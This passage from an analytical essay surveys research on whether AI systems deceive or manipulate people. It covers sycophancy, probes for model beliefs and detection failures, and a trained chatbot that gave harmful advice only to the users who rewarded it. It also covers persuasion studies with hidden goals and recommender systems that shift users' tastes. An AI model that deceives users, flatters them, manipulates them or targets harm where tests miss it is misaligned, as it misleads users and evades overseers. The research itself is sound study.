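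The critique greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about normal training, but the flawed version is still a useful case for asking whether aims matter. A model that can't see most of the story guesses an answer and then produces whatever argument sounds best. It doesn't represent its answer as false, so it doesn't strategically deceive anyone in Thormann's sense. On the function account, though, its invented quotations are plausible examples of deception, because training kept them for being convincing. If a person who bluffed like this would be deceiving the judges, that is a reason to think Thormann's definition is too strict.

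### More recent tests

Later studies have looked for misleading behaviour in models that their developers had already trained. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models talk to each other. In one scenario, a seller who knows a house's true features tries to get a buyer to visit it. After each turn, another model estimates the buyer's beliefs, and the researchers compare those estimates with the facts.

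In a test of eight models, the models were deceptive in about 26% of turns even when their instructions seemed harmless, and those trained with RLHF averaged 43%. Further training that rewarded models for leaving the listener with accurate beliefs reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other models trained to follow instructions.

This way of measuring deception matched human judgements better than the existing measures the researchers tried, some of which count false statements. This somewhat supports the effects account. But the seller's instructions include the facts about the house, so a false statement from the seller is rarely an honest mistake. We therefore can't infer from this result whether people would also call a sincere error deceptive.

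Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tried to measure aims and beliefs separately. They gave 16 leading models questions that contained no instruction to deceive. One score measured how far a model's answers leaned toward some hidden objective, and the other how far they conflicted with what the model otherwise seemed to believe. For most models, both scores rose together as the questions became harder.

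Random mistakes wouldn't consistently go in the same direction, so the result suggests a cause other than chance. It isn't clear that the cause is an aim to mislead. Harder questions also cause more ordinary confusion, and a trained habit can bias answers in one direction as consistently as an intention can.

### Where sycophancy comes from

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts a chatbot's agreement as sycophancy only when the user's stated opinion changes the answer, because agreeing with a correct user isn't sycophantic. Researchers can check this by asking the same question with and without the opinion. Sycophancy in a broad sense is common. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions that found it in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed.

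The same paper also describes an experiment in which agreeable chatbots made users' attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led users to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) similarly summarizes other findings that people become more confident without necessarily getting closer to the truth. The effects account is meant to identify these harms, which occur whatever the chatbot is aiming at. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that more agreement doesn't always increase trust, because the effect depends on the task and on how the chatbot expresses its agreement.

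Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families, from base models to finished ones, to find out where in training sycophancy starts (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026). They gave each version multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability it assigned to each option.

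Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and a particular wrong answer 0.10. Yao and colleagues measure the right answer's lead as the logarithm of the ratio between them, here ln(0.80 ÷ 0.10) = 2.1. If a user then suggests the wrong answer and the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.30, the lead drops to 0.7. The suggestion has changed the probabilities a lot, although the model still gives the same answer. Researchers who count only changed answers would miss this effect, and could mistake a confident model for one that ignores the user.

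The researchers found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. Base models already gave weight to claims in the question, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. But they largely kept their answers when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training changed its answer more often than its base model did. When the objection named another answer, most of these versions abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones.

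Models seem to learn to defer to professors from predicting human writing, and doing so is often sensible. When it leads to a false answer, the case is close to the seahorse emoji error. Giving way to objections is harder to excuse as an error, because a model that was reconsidering should be more reluctant to give up an answer it was surer of. Yao and colleagues call what they found compliance, which is still not an aim to mislead. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

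### Looking for beliefs and goals inside models

If aims matter, researchers need a way to find them. They often start by looking for a model's beliefs. They feed the model many true and false sentences and record its *activations*, the numbers its middle layers produce while processing each sentence. They then use these numbers to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the true sentences from the false ones. A probe typically multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If it also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about truth.

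Several studies have found such information, but that doesn't mean the model uses it. A doctor can estimate people's ages from X-rays of their bones, although the bones don't use that information for anything. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four criteria for counting an internal pattern as a belief, which Thormann summarises:

- *Accuracy.* The pattern is mostly right about subjects on which the model gives competent answers.
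- *Coherence.* The model's patterns don't contradict one another.
- *Uniformity.* Similar patterns represent truth across many different subjects.
- *Use.* The model relies on the pattern when it produces its answers.

Use is the hardest to establish. Researchers have edited a model's stored facts so that it places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, which shows that some internal states control answers. But they located those states without the probes used to look for truth, so it isn't clear that probes also find states that control answers. Patterns that seem to track truth may instead track something that usually accompanies it in human writing, such as what is socially acceptable to say.

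There is also some evidence of goal-like states. In experiments that Thormann describes, Yang and colleagues told models either to lie or to answer honestly about true and false statements. The four combinations of instruction and statement type produced distinguishable activations. In the last layers of models that could lie, the patterns for true and false statements swapped when the models were told to lie. When the researchers replaced the activations from lying with those from honest answering, the models answered honestly.

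These models appear to represent what is true separately from what they will output. But the researchers had told them to lie, and a model can follow that instruction by reversing its answer, without representing what anyone will believe. An aim to mislead also concerns what the listener will believe. Zhu and colleagues found that probes of a model's internal state could read what a character in a story believes and whether that belief is true. Models may therefore represent other people's beliefs, but nobody has yet shown that they use these representations to choose answers that mislead users.

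A probe that detects deception in the laboratory may fail elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that had almost perfectly detected a model trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, and found that it did no better than chance on their own misleading models. This may be a limitation of the method, but a model that was guessing might not represent its answers as false, so there would be no hidden belief to find.

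A model's written reasoning may also be evidence of whether it aims to mislead. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice in them as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their own good. The notes seem to show an aim to mislead, but the researchers warn against taking them at face value, because they may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

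### Reflexes and adaptation

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a chatbot falsely telling someone that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The chatbot might have no accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It might have the evidence but go along with what the user seems to think, because training rewarded agreement. Or it might have a goal, such as keeping the user talking, and choose the claim because the user's belief in it would serve that goal. The sentence is the same in each case, so we can't tell from reading it which explanation is right. Shi and colleagues treat these as points on a continuum, and a single answer may have more than one cause.

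An AI system that learned in training to agree with people may do so by reflex, as an opossum plays dead. If a system instead adapts to the listener when it misleads, it can also succeed in situations that its training never covered.

Williams and colleagues' most worrying result falls somewhere between the two. In some of their therapy conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while behaving normally with everyone else. In one sense it had clearly adapted to its listeners, but it might only have learned to link certain descriptions with certain replies, in which case its behaviour would be a reflex with a very specific trigger. Either way, the harm to the 2% would be the same, and the behaviour would be just as hard to catch in general tests.

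An experiment could build on the booking conversations to test whether a chatbot's false claim is a reflex or adapts to the customer. Suppose a chatbot rewarded in training for satisfied users tells a customer that a failed booking went through. Researchers would first give a fresh copy of the chatbot the error message from that booking, with no customer to please, and ask whether the booking went through. If it said yes, it had misread the message, and the false claim was an error like Mary's. If it said no, they could change what the customer knows and wants to see whether the claim changes too.

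| What the customer writes | A reflex predicts | Adaptation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| "Is my flight booked?" | "Yes, it's booked." | "Yes, it's booked." |
| "The airline has no record of my booking." | "It's booked." | An excuse for the missing record, or an admission |
| "I've changed my mind and hope it didn't go through." | "It's booked." | The truth, which now pleases the customer |

The customers' messages would have to describe situations that weren't in the training data, because a model with enough separate reflexes could appear to adapt in familiar ones. Researchers would also need to word each message in many different ways, to avoid the wording problem that made Ward and colleagues' test for intention hard to interpret.

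A chatbot that passed all these tests for adaptation might still be predicting ratings without representing beliefs. Thormann suggests looking inside the model to find out. Researchers would train a probe to detect when the model represents someone as acquiring a false belief, and check whether that representation is active as the model finishes a misleading answer. If disrupting the representation made the model worse at misleading people but left its other abilities intact, the representation was probably helping it to deceive.

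In the booking example, researchers could also keep the customer's message the same and change only the model's representation of what the customer knows. If the chatbot then began making excuses for a missing record that nobody had mentioned, it would be hard to call its behaviour a reflex. If its behaviour stayed the same, the test would be less conclusive, because the researchers might have changed the wrong part of the model.

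## Can true statements or open influence be deceitful?

Even if researchers could prove that a chatbot was trying to win over a voter, they would still have to decide whether it deceives her when everything it tells her is true, and whether it can deceive her once she knows what it is trying to do. The accounts differ on both points. Evans and colleagues' standard forbids only false statements, but under the intention, function and effects accounts, true statements can also deceive. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation has to be hidden, and Klenk and Cohen disagree.

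### True facts, chosen for effect

A rule against false statements is easier to enforce, as Evans and colleagues argued, and speakers can follow it without knowing what each listener will infer. It also seems fair, because nobody can include everything. We don't expect a campaign leaflet, for example, to give half its space to the other party's arguments. A reader who learns three true facts about a policy also has more evidence than before and can look for the rest.

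How much we can learn from a fact depends on how it reached us. Suppose there are ten studies of a job-training scheme, five favourable and five unfavourable. Each study had a two-in-three chance of being favourable if the scheme works, and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't. Maria thinks the scheme is as likely to work as not. A language model picks three of the favourable studies and reports each one to her accurately, as in Selective truth.

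If Maria takes the three studies for a fair sample, each one doubles the odds that the scheme works. Together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89. If she knows that the model searched all ten studies for three good ones, she learns only that at least three exist. The chance of that is 99.7% if the scheme works, but still 70% if it doesn't, so her estimate should rise only to 0.997 ÷ (0.997 + 0.701), or 0.59. If she reads all ten, the results cancel out and her estimate stays at 0.5.

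| What Maria sees and knows | Her estimate that the scheme works |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| Three favourable studies, which she takes for a fair sample | 0.89 |
| The same three, knowing how the model chose them | 0.59 |
| All ten studies | 0.50 |

Nothing in the message is false, but it makes Maria far too confident if she is wrong about how the model chose its facts. Someone who thinks deceit requires a false statement can reply that the wrong assumption was hers. That reply is good if the studies are on a leaflet with a party's name on it, but much weaker if they come from a chatbot that its developer presents as an impartial assistant, because the presentation encourages that assumption.

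So the two questions are connected. One-sided truths mislead Maria mostly because she doesn't realise that they are one-sided.

### Advertising that everyone recognises

People who think deceit has to be hidden can argue that influence stops being deceitful once its target understands it, and they can use advertising as an example. A viewer who sees an ad with a car on an empty mountain road knows that the manufacturer chose the road, and allows for it. If she buys the car and regrets it, she can't complain that anyone misled her about what she was watching.

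Being open about the aim doesn't prevent deceit when the content is false. Everybody knows a used-car dealer wants a sale, but a dealer who winds back the mileage counter still deceives the customer. Openness matters more when every claim is true, but even then it helps only people who know how far to discount what they hear. Maria could correct her estimate to 0.59 because she knew how many studies there were and how the model had picked them, but someone watching a car advertisement doesn't have such exact information.

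Smith and colleagues cite older evidence that disclosure can also backfire. In this research, which includes work on advisers with conflicts of interest, disclosure sometimes led people to give biased advice too much weight, or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. This shows that open influence can do harm, but not that the harm is deceit, since someone who gives in to pressure they can see may have no false belief.

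It also matters what is disclosed. Knowing only that a machine wrote a message seems to protect people very little. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research that did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive.

### Facts, falsehoods and persuasion

The largest experiments on falsehood come from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular view. Participants rated their agreement with that view before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Each model followed a randomly chosen strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or presenting as many facts as possible.

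Concentrating on facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved people by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies that presented more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, but many of the extra claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newest version of GPT-4o in the study to rely on information, an automated fact-check rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across the experiments.

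The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it simply to use information. Across all the conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. But the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the Llama test reveals little about how persuasive wholesale invention would be.

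Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations. They also asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the answers and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard accurate ones, and the two kinds of claim were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

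If that is right, a rule against false statements would leave most of the influence in place. The rule would still be worth having, because people apparently can't screen out falsehoods themselves. But we can't tell from these experiments whether the remaining influence would be misleading. Most of the outcomes were policy opinions, which are not simply true or false, and the researchers didn't compare them with what each person would have thought after hearing both sides. An argument for one side can move someone toward their own considered view as easily as away from it.

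The experiments by Costello and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since telling GPT-4o to be truthful removed about two-thirds of its effect when it argued for conspiracy theories. The likely explanation is that few true facts support a false theory, while plenty support each side of a dispute about taxes or housing. A truthfulness rule should therefore protect people most on questions with a factual answer and least in politics and shopping, where cases like Selective truth mostly arise.

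Less evidence supports the most alarming part of Selective truth, in which the model writes a different message for each of a million people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, giving models information about the person they were talking to, such as their initial opinion, their reasons for it and in some versions their age and politics, increased the models' persuasiveness by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1 point. Using one good set of facts for everybody worked almost as well as tailoring the message. The models were from 2025 or earlier and had fairly little information about each person, and a system that had years of someone's messages might do better.

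Neither project varied what people knew about the persuader's aim, so neither is evidence about whether influence has to be hidden.

### Manipulative techniques and their success

A model can use manipulative techniques without changing anybody's mind, and it can also change minds by other means. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* separately measures how often models use these techniques (*propensity*) and how successful the techniques are (*efficacy*).

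The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds, or a choice between two fictitious food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one option. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option but was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest talked to the same model, instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. They tracked eight of these techniques, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency, and blaming or disparaging other groups.

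In the policy conversations, the model instructed to manipulate used at least one technique in 30.3% of its replies, and the model with only a hidden goal did so in 8.8%. The next table shows what share of the people who at first preferred the other option switched sides.

| Topic | Read slanted cards | Talked to a model with a hidden goal | Talked to a model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
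| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policies and funds, the gap between the two versions of the model is small enough to be due to chance, although one version used over three times as many manipulative techniques, at least in the policy conversations. But the techniques did produce more switching between supplements, and in the investment task they more often strengthened the views of people who already tended to agree with the model.

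Some techniques may have backfired. People changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have resorted to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

This is a problem for detecting harmful influence by checking for suspicious techniques. The model with only a hidden goal would pass most such checks, yet it changed nearly as many minds about policies and funds. On a view like Susser's, concealing the goal could be enough to make its influence manipulative. On the effects account, we would need to know whether the people who switched would have approved of it after studying the question.

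We can't tell from the studies how much hiding the goal mattered, because it was hidden from everyone who talked to the model. The studies also don't compare slanted information with honest information, because the cards were one-sided too. The table mostly compares a conversation with reading. The researchers used a language model to count techniques rather than false statements. It did well on clear examples, but on a set of difficult ones it agreed with human judges only 57% of the time.

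### A chatbot with a hidden incentive

In the DeepMind studies, the hidden goal was to promote an option that might have suited the participant well. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden goals that were bad for the user with ones that were good. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help, and discussed it with GPT-4o. For some participants the model had a harmful hidden goal, such as encouraging risky investments or making a lonely person depend on the chatbot. For others it had a beneficial one, and for the rest it had none.

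Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. The odds of moving toward the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful incentive. Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of manipulation because it counts changes in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden incentive.

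The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using existing tests for lies, unfairness and manipulative language. Nearly all the scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. The correlation was 0.004 for a rating of truthfulness. The strongest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was still weak at 0.14.

Supporters of the effects account can take this as a reason to test people instead of transcripts. Others can reply that a test for lies was never meant to predict whether lies succeed, since a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. The result is also weaker evidence against the tests because it concerns how far people's views moved, regardless of direction. Someone who saw through the chatbot and moved sharply away from its view counts the same as someone who moved just as far toward it.

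The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the incentive. The model with a hidden incentive was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, so either could explain why it influenced people. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which a hidden objective alone pushed people toward harmful financial and emotional choices almost as effectively as a hidden objective combined with psychological strategies. That agrees with most of the DeepMind results. But testing whether the hiding matters would require telling people about the objective and seeing whether they are still influenced.

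### Exposing the tactics

In the trial by Smith and colleagues, the chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and labels on its manipulative replies removed almost four-fifths of its effect. This result is the best experimental support for the view that this kind of influence depends on being hidden.

The labels also made people trust the chatbot less. People who saw them rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.0 for people who didn't, and they considered its advice more biased. They were also less willing to act on the advice, though this difference was smaller. Over a third of their messages still continued the conversation without any sign of resistance, so some people evidently kept cooperating with a chatbot they had reason to distrust. Smith and colleagues found that people who did this more often tended to move further toward the chatbot's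 aim, but this may be because people who were easier to persuade had less wish to argue.

People who saw the labels still moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's aim, possibly because some of its influence works even when people can see it. Chance alone would not often produce a shift that large. But the trial had no honest chatbot for comparison, and discussing investing for ten minutes might shift people's views slightly whoever they talk to.

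A more serious problem is that, besides revealing an aim, the labels highlighted the suspect phrase and explained how it might be influencing the reader. People may have resisted because these explanations gave them good reasons to doubt the advice, in which case a bare statement such as "this assistant earns a commission" might have much less effect. People may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to resist. The study took place in one sitting, so we don't know whether people would stop reading the labels after a month, as they do with many other warnings.

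### Suggestions in the user's own words

Influence is harder to notice when it comes as a suggested ending to one's own sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. According to 500 independent readers, posts written with the assistant leaned further toward that side. The opinions these writers stated in a survey afterwards had shifted the same way.

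Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two more experiments with 2,582 people writing about social issues. Attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice the bias in its suggestions or the effect on themselves. The shift was larger than when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

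These experiments fit badly with any account of deceit that requires a false statement. A suggestion such as "social media helps people stay in touch" is hardly false, and a user who accepts it is the one asserting it. Most people were unaware of the influence, which fits the view that deceit must be hidden. But on that view the warnings should have helped, and they didn't.

One way to reconcile this with the trial of labels is that a general warning doesn't tell people which suggestion to distrust, or when. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners about flattering chatbots were also general, and also had little effect. Or writing something down may make people more committed to it, so that knowing where the words came from makes no difference. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which explanation is right. Both writing studies measured opinions soon after a short task, so they don't show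 whether the effects of biased suggestions would build up or fade over years of use.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic can accept all these results and say that they describe ordinary persuasion. Lobbyists choose which facts to present, shop assistants hide their commission, and speechwriters write words that other people deliver as their own. If AI systems do the same things in the same way, their behaviour doesn't require a new concept of deceit.

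The best evidence for this comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to discuss a UK policy by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. They beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes.

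The AI systems' lead seems to have come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI systems lost their advantage over debaters who had practised against them. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive. These results give no evidence that the AI systems used a hidden method of persuasion.

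When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effects had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI systems and from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4 for the human persuaders. Participants in these studies were paid, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters will spend that long discussing housing policy with a chatbot designed to change their mind, and how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Much human political advocacy is also misleading, so AI persuasion might leave people better informed than whatever it replaces.

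The sceptic seems to be right that AI persuasion works like human persuasion. But if it does, AI can also deceive in the ways people do. A chatbot could mislead someone with a true statement, as Mary did with her answer about Valentino. The similarity is therefore a reason to hold AI systems to the same standards as people, rather than to exempt them.

Volume may also matter more than the sceptic allows. Nobody can check 37 claims during a chat, and people in these experiments could hardly tell when a partner was giving them inaccurate ones. Tarsney tolerated mild deception between people because they are roughly equal in skill and can allow for each other's tricks. Both assumptions are doubtful when an opponent writes five times as much in a hundredth of the time, even if its tricks are familiar. The advantage extends to actions as well as opinions. In another of the experiments, participants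 could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, although neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

The human persuaders in this comparison were all strangers typing messages. A friend or a family doctor might have persuaded people more than the AI did. People also weren't told whether their partner was human, so the comparison doesn't test the sceptic's parallel with advertising, which depends on what people do when they know what they are dealing with.

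### Results that would favour each side

An experiment could show which of these features cause harm, though it couldn't settle what the word "deceit" means. Researchers would choose a question with plenty of well-organised evidence and have a chatbot discuss it in three ways. One group would hear true facts that fairly represent the evidence, another would hear only true facts that favour one side, and the third would hear some false claims as well. Everyone would have to receive the same number of claims, in messages of the same length, because volume alone is so persuasive. Half of each group would also learn, in a sentence or two, what the chatbot was trying to achieve and how it had chosen its material. A separate group would study all the evidence for several days, to provide an estimate of what people think when they are well informed.

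Suppose nobody knows the chatbot's aim. If people who heard only one-sided truths end up about as far from the well-informed view as people who heard falsehoods, that favours the accounts on which true statements can deceive. If they end up close to the people who heard a fair selection of truths, and only the falsehoods mislead anyone, then a rule against false statements would be enough protection, and the case for a broader concept of deceit would be much weaker.

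To test whether hiding the influence matters, researchers would compare people who heard the same one-sided truths with and without the disclosure. They would have to check that people understood the disclosure, since influence isn't open if nobody takes in the notice. If people who can correctly state the chatbot's aim end up near those who heard a fair selection, that favours the view that such influence must be hidden to mislead. If they end up as far from the well-informed view as people who got no disclosure, then openness is no defence, and recognised advertising is a worse model for AI persuasion than it seems.

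## What if the system changes what a person wants?

Researchers can check a voter's beliefs about a job-training scheme against the evidence, but they have no similar standard for a viewer's taste in videos. Accounts of deceit that require a false belief therefore don't cover changes in taste, no matter how much a year of recommendations changes what the viewer wants.

The same difficulty arises when a system changes a person's habits of attention. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) reports Delacroix's argument that chatbots' misleading answers are less dangerous than their effect on how people pay attention and how they normally live with disagreement and uncertainty. Someone who gets used to settling questions in ten seconds may lose patience with harder ones without believing anything false.

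The viewer may still falsely believe that the service only shows them what they like, when it has also helped to determine what they like. A company that encourages this belief may well be deceiving people about its product. But correcting the belief would leave the new taste in place, so the belief can't be the whole problem.

### Why predictable users are worth more

A recommender does well when it correctly predicts what someone will watch. Its predictions can improve because it gets better at predicting or because the person becomes more predictable. Carroll and colleagues give the second possibility as one reason why recommenders may have an incentive to influence users. In the earlier example of cooking and quarrel videos, changing the viewer's taste helped the recommender because the viewer then watched each video for longer. Such a change can also help when the new videos hold the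 viewer for slightly less time than the old ones, if the viewer becomes easier to predict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer wants cooking videos on half of all evenings and football videos on the other half. The recommender picks one video an evening and can't tell which kind the viewer wants. The viewer watches for 20 minutes if the video suits the mood and skips it if it doesn't. The recommender is right half the time, so the viewer watches for an average of 10 minutes an evening, or 5 hours in a 30-day month. The viewer watches videos of people quarrelling for only 6 minutes an evening at first, or 3 hours a month. But after a month of nothing else, the viewer wants them every evening and watches for 18 minutes, or 9 hours a month.

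| What the recommender does | First month | Second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the current taste | 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Shifts the taste, then serves the new one | 3 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |

A recommender will serve a viewer's current taste if it plans one month ahead, but will shift that taste if it plans two months ahead. Shifting the taste helps only because the recommender no longer has to guess the viewer's mood. If it could already tell which mood the viewer was in, it would get 10 hours a month from the existing taste and have no reason to shift it.

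*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this incentive in a simulation. The simulated users chose less randomly with some tastes than with others, and they drifted toward tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. A recommender that maximised long-run engagement drove users into one narrow range of tastes. One that maximised engagement step by step pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

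Because the users were simulated, the researchers could score the chosen items by the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained a long-run recommender to do well on all three scores together.

| Tastes used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run, trained on all three scores |
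|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that looked only at engagement would choose the long-run recommender, which performs worst when judged by its users' original tastes. The researchers built in both the reward for predictability and the way tastes change, so this isn't evidence that any real service behaves this way. But it does suggest that ordinary engagement figures would not reveal the problem if it occurred.

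Making recommenders short-sighted is only a partial remedy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it, and YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this. But a system that plans further ahead also counts more of the later gains from changing a person's tastes. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about this for a simple model with two possible tastes, where the change can't be reversed. If the new taste gives the system a higher average reward than it could ever get from the old one, a system that plans far enough ahead always does better by causing the change. In the cooking and football example, the change loses 2 hours in the first month and gains 4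 in every month after that.

### What happens on real feeds

Real feeds change what people do, but it is much harder to tell whether they change what people want. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms boosted clips of 28 celebrities telling viewers to get some sleep. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The platform stopped boosting the clips to each user after they had received one, but the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

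Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When those users responded to the clips, the system began to offer them more. On this explanation, the taste already existed. But a system that creates a taste can leave the same record, with little interest before and a lot afterwards. The company in Shifted taste could always say that the viewer would have liked those videos all along.

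A study of X, formerly Twitter, provides better evidence of a lasting change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them finished the study. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their party loyalties did not detectably change. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

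The researchers attribute this difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off, which changed what their chronological feed showed. This is good evidence that a commercial feed can have a lasting effect on what people care about. It doesn't show that the system was built to have this effect, or that the change made anyone easier to predict. The effects were also modest, and they appeared in a group of about 1,200 people who had chosen a setting that most users leave alone.

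An experiment in India seems to suggest the opposite. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports that a TikTok-like platform gave 2 million users random posts instead of a personalised feed, while 6 million others kept theirs. Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts about India's Muslim minority and spent 35% less time on the app. But they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and their political attitudes were no different from other users'. Kalra concludes that people's tastes are largely fixed, and that some users seek out what the feed no longer shows them.

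These two results are compatible. Both studies found that taking a personalised feed away does little to the attitudes of people who already have one. If the feed shaped their tastes during their first months on the app, removing it later would not reveal that. Researchers would need to start with new users, which is roughly what the X study did with people who had been avoiding the algorithm.

Clicks are also a poor guide to what people want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users about tweets from their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm favoured angrier and more hostile tweets, and users did not prefer the political ones it selected. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults' rankings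 of posts by what they said they wanted to see differed from the engagement-based feed even more than a random feed did. Neither study measured whether people's tastes changed. But a company that treats every click as a preference could take a habit its users dislike as evidence that it is giving them what they want.

Users can also resist a system's influence by changing how much they engage with its recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models this behavior and finds that it can limit the drift in users' opinions, though they also consume less content. Real people may not notice the drift in time to respond.

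### Steering choices and perceptions

A system can also steer people's choices without changing what they want. In an experiment in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), 157 participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, a computer program decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 payments to each, so neither square was better overall. Even so, participants chose the square the program was steering them toward 70% of the time.

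The researchers had trained a neural network to imitate 484 earlier players, then let the program practise on the imitation. In simulations, the program often began by rewarding the target square several times in a row. Once the player was likely to choose that square again, the program assigned payments to the other square, where the player wouldn't find them. If the player switched anyway, the program briefly made the target pay more often.

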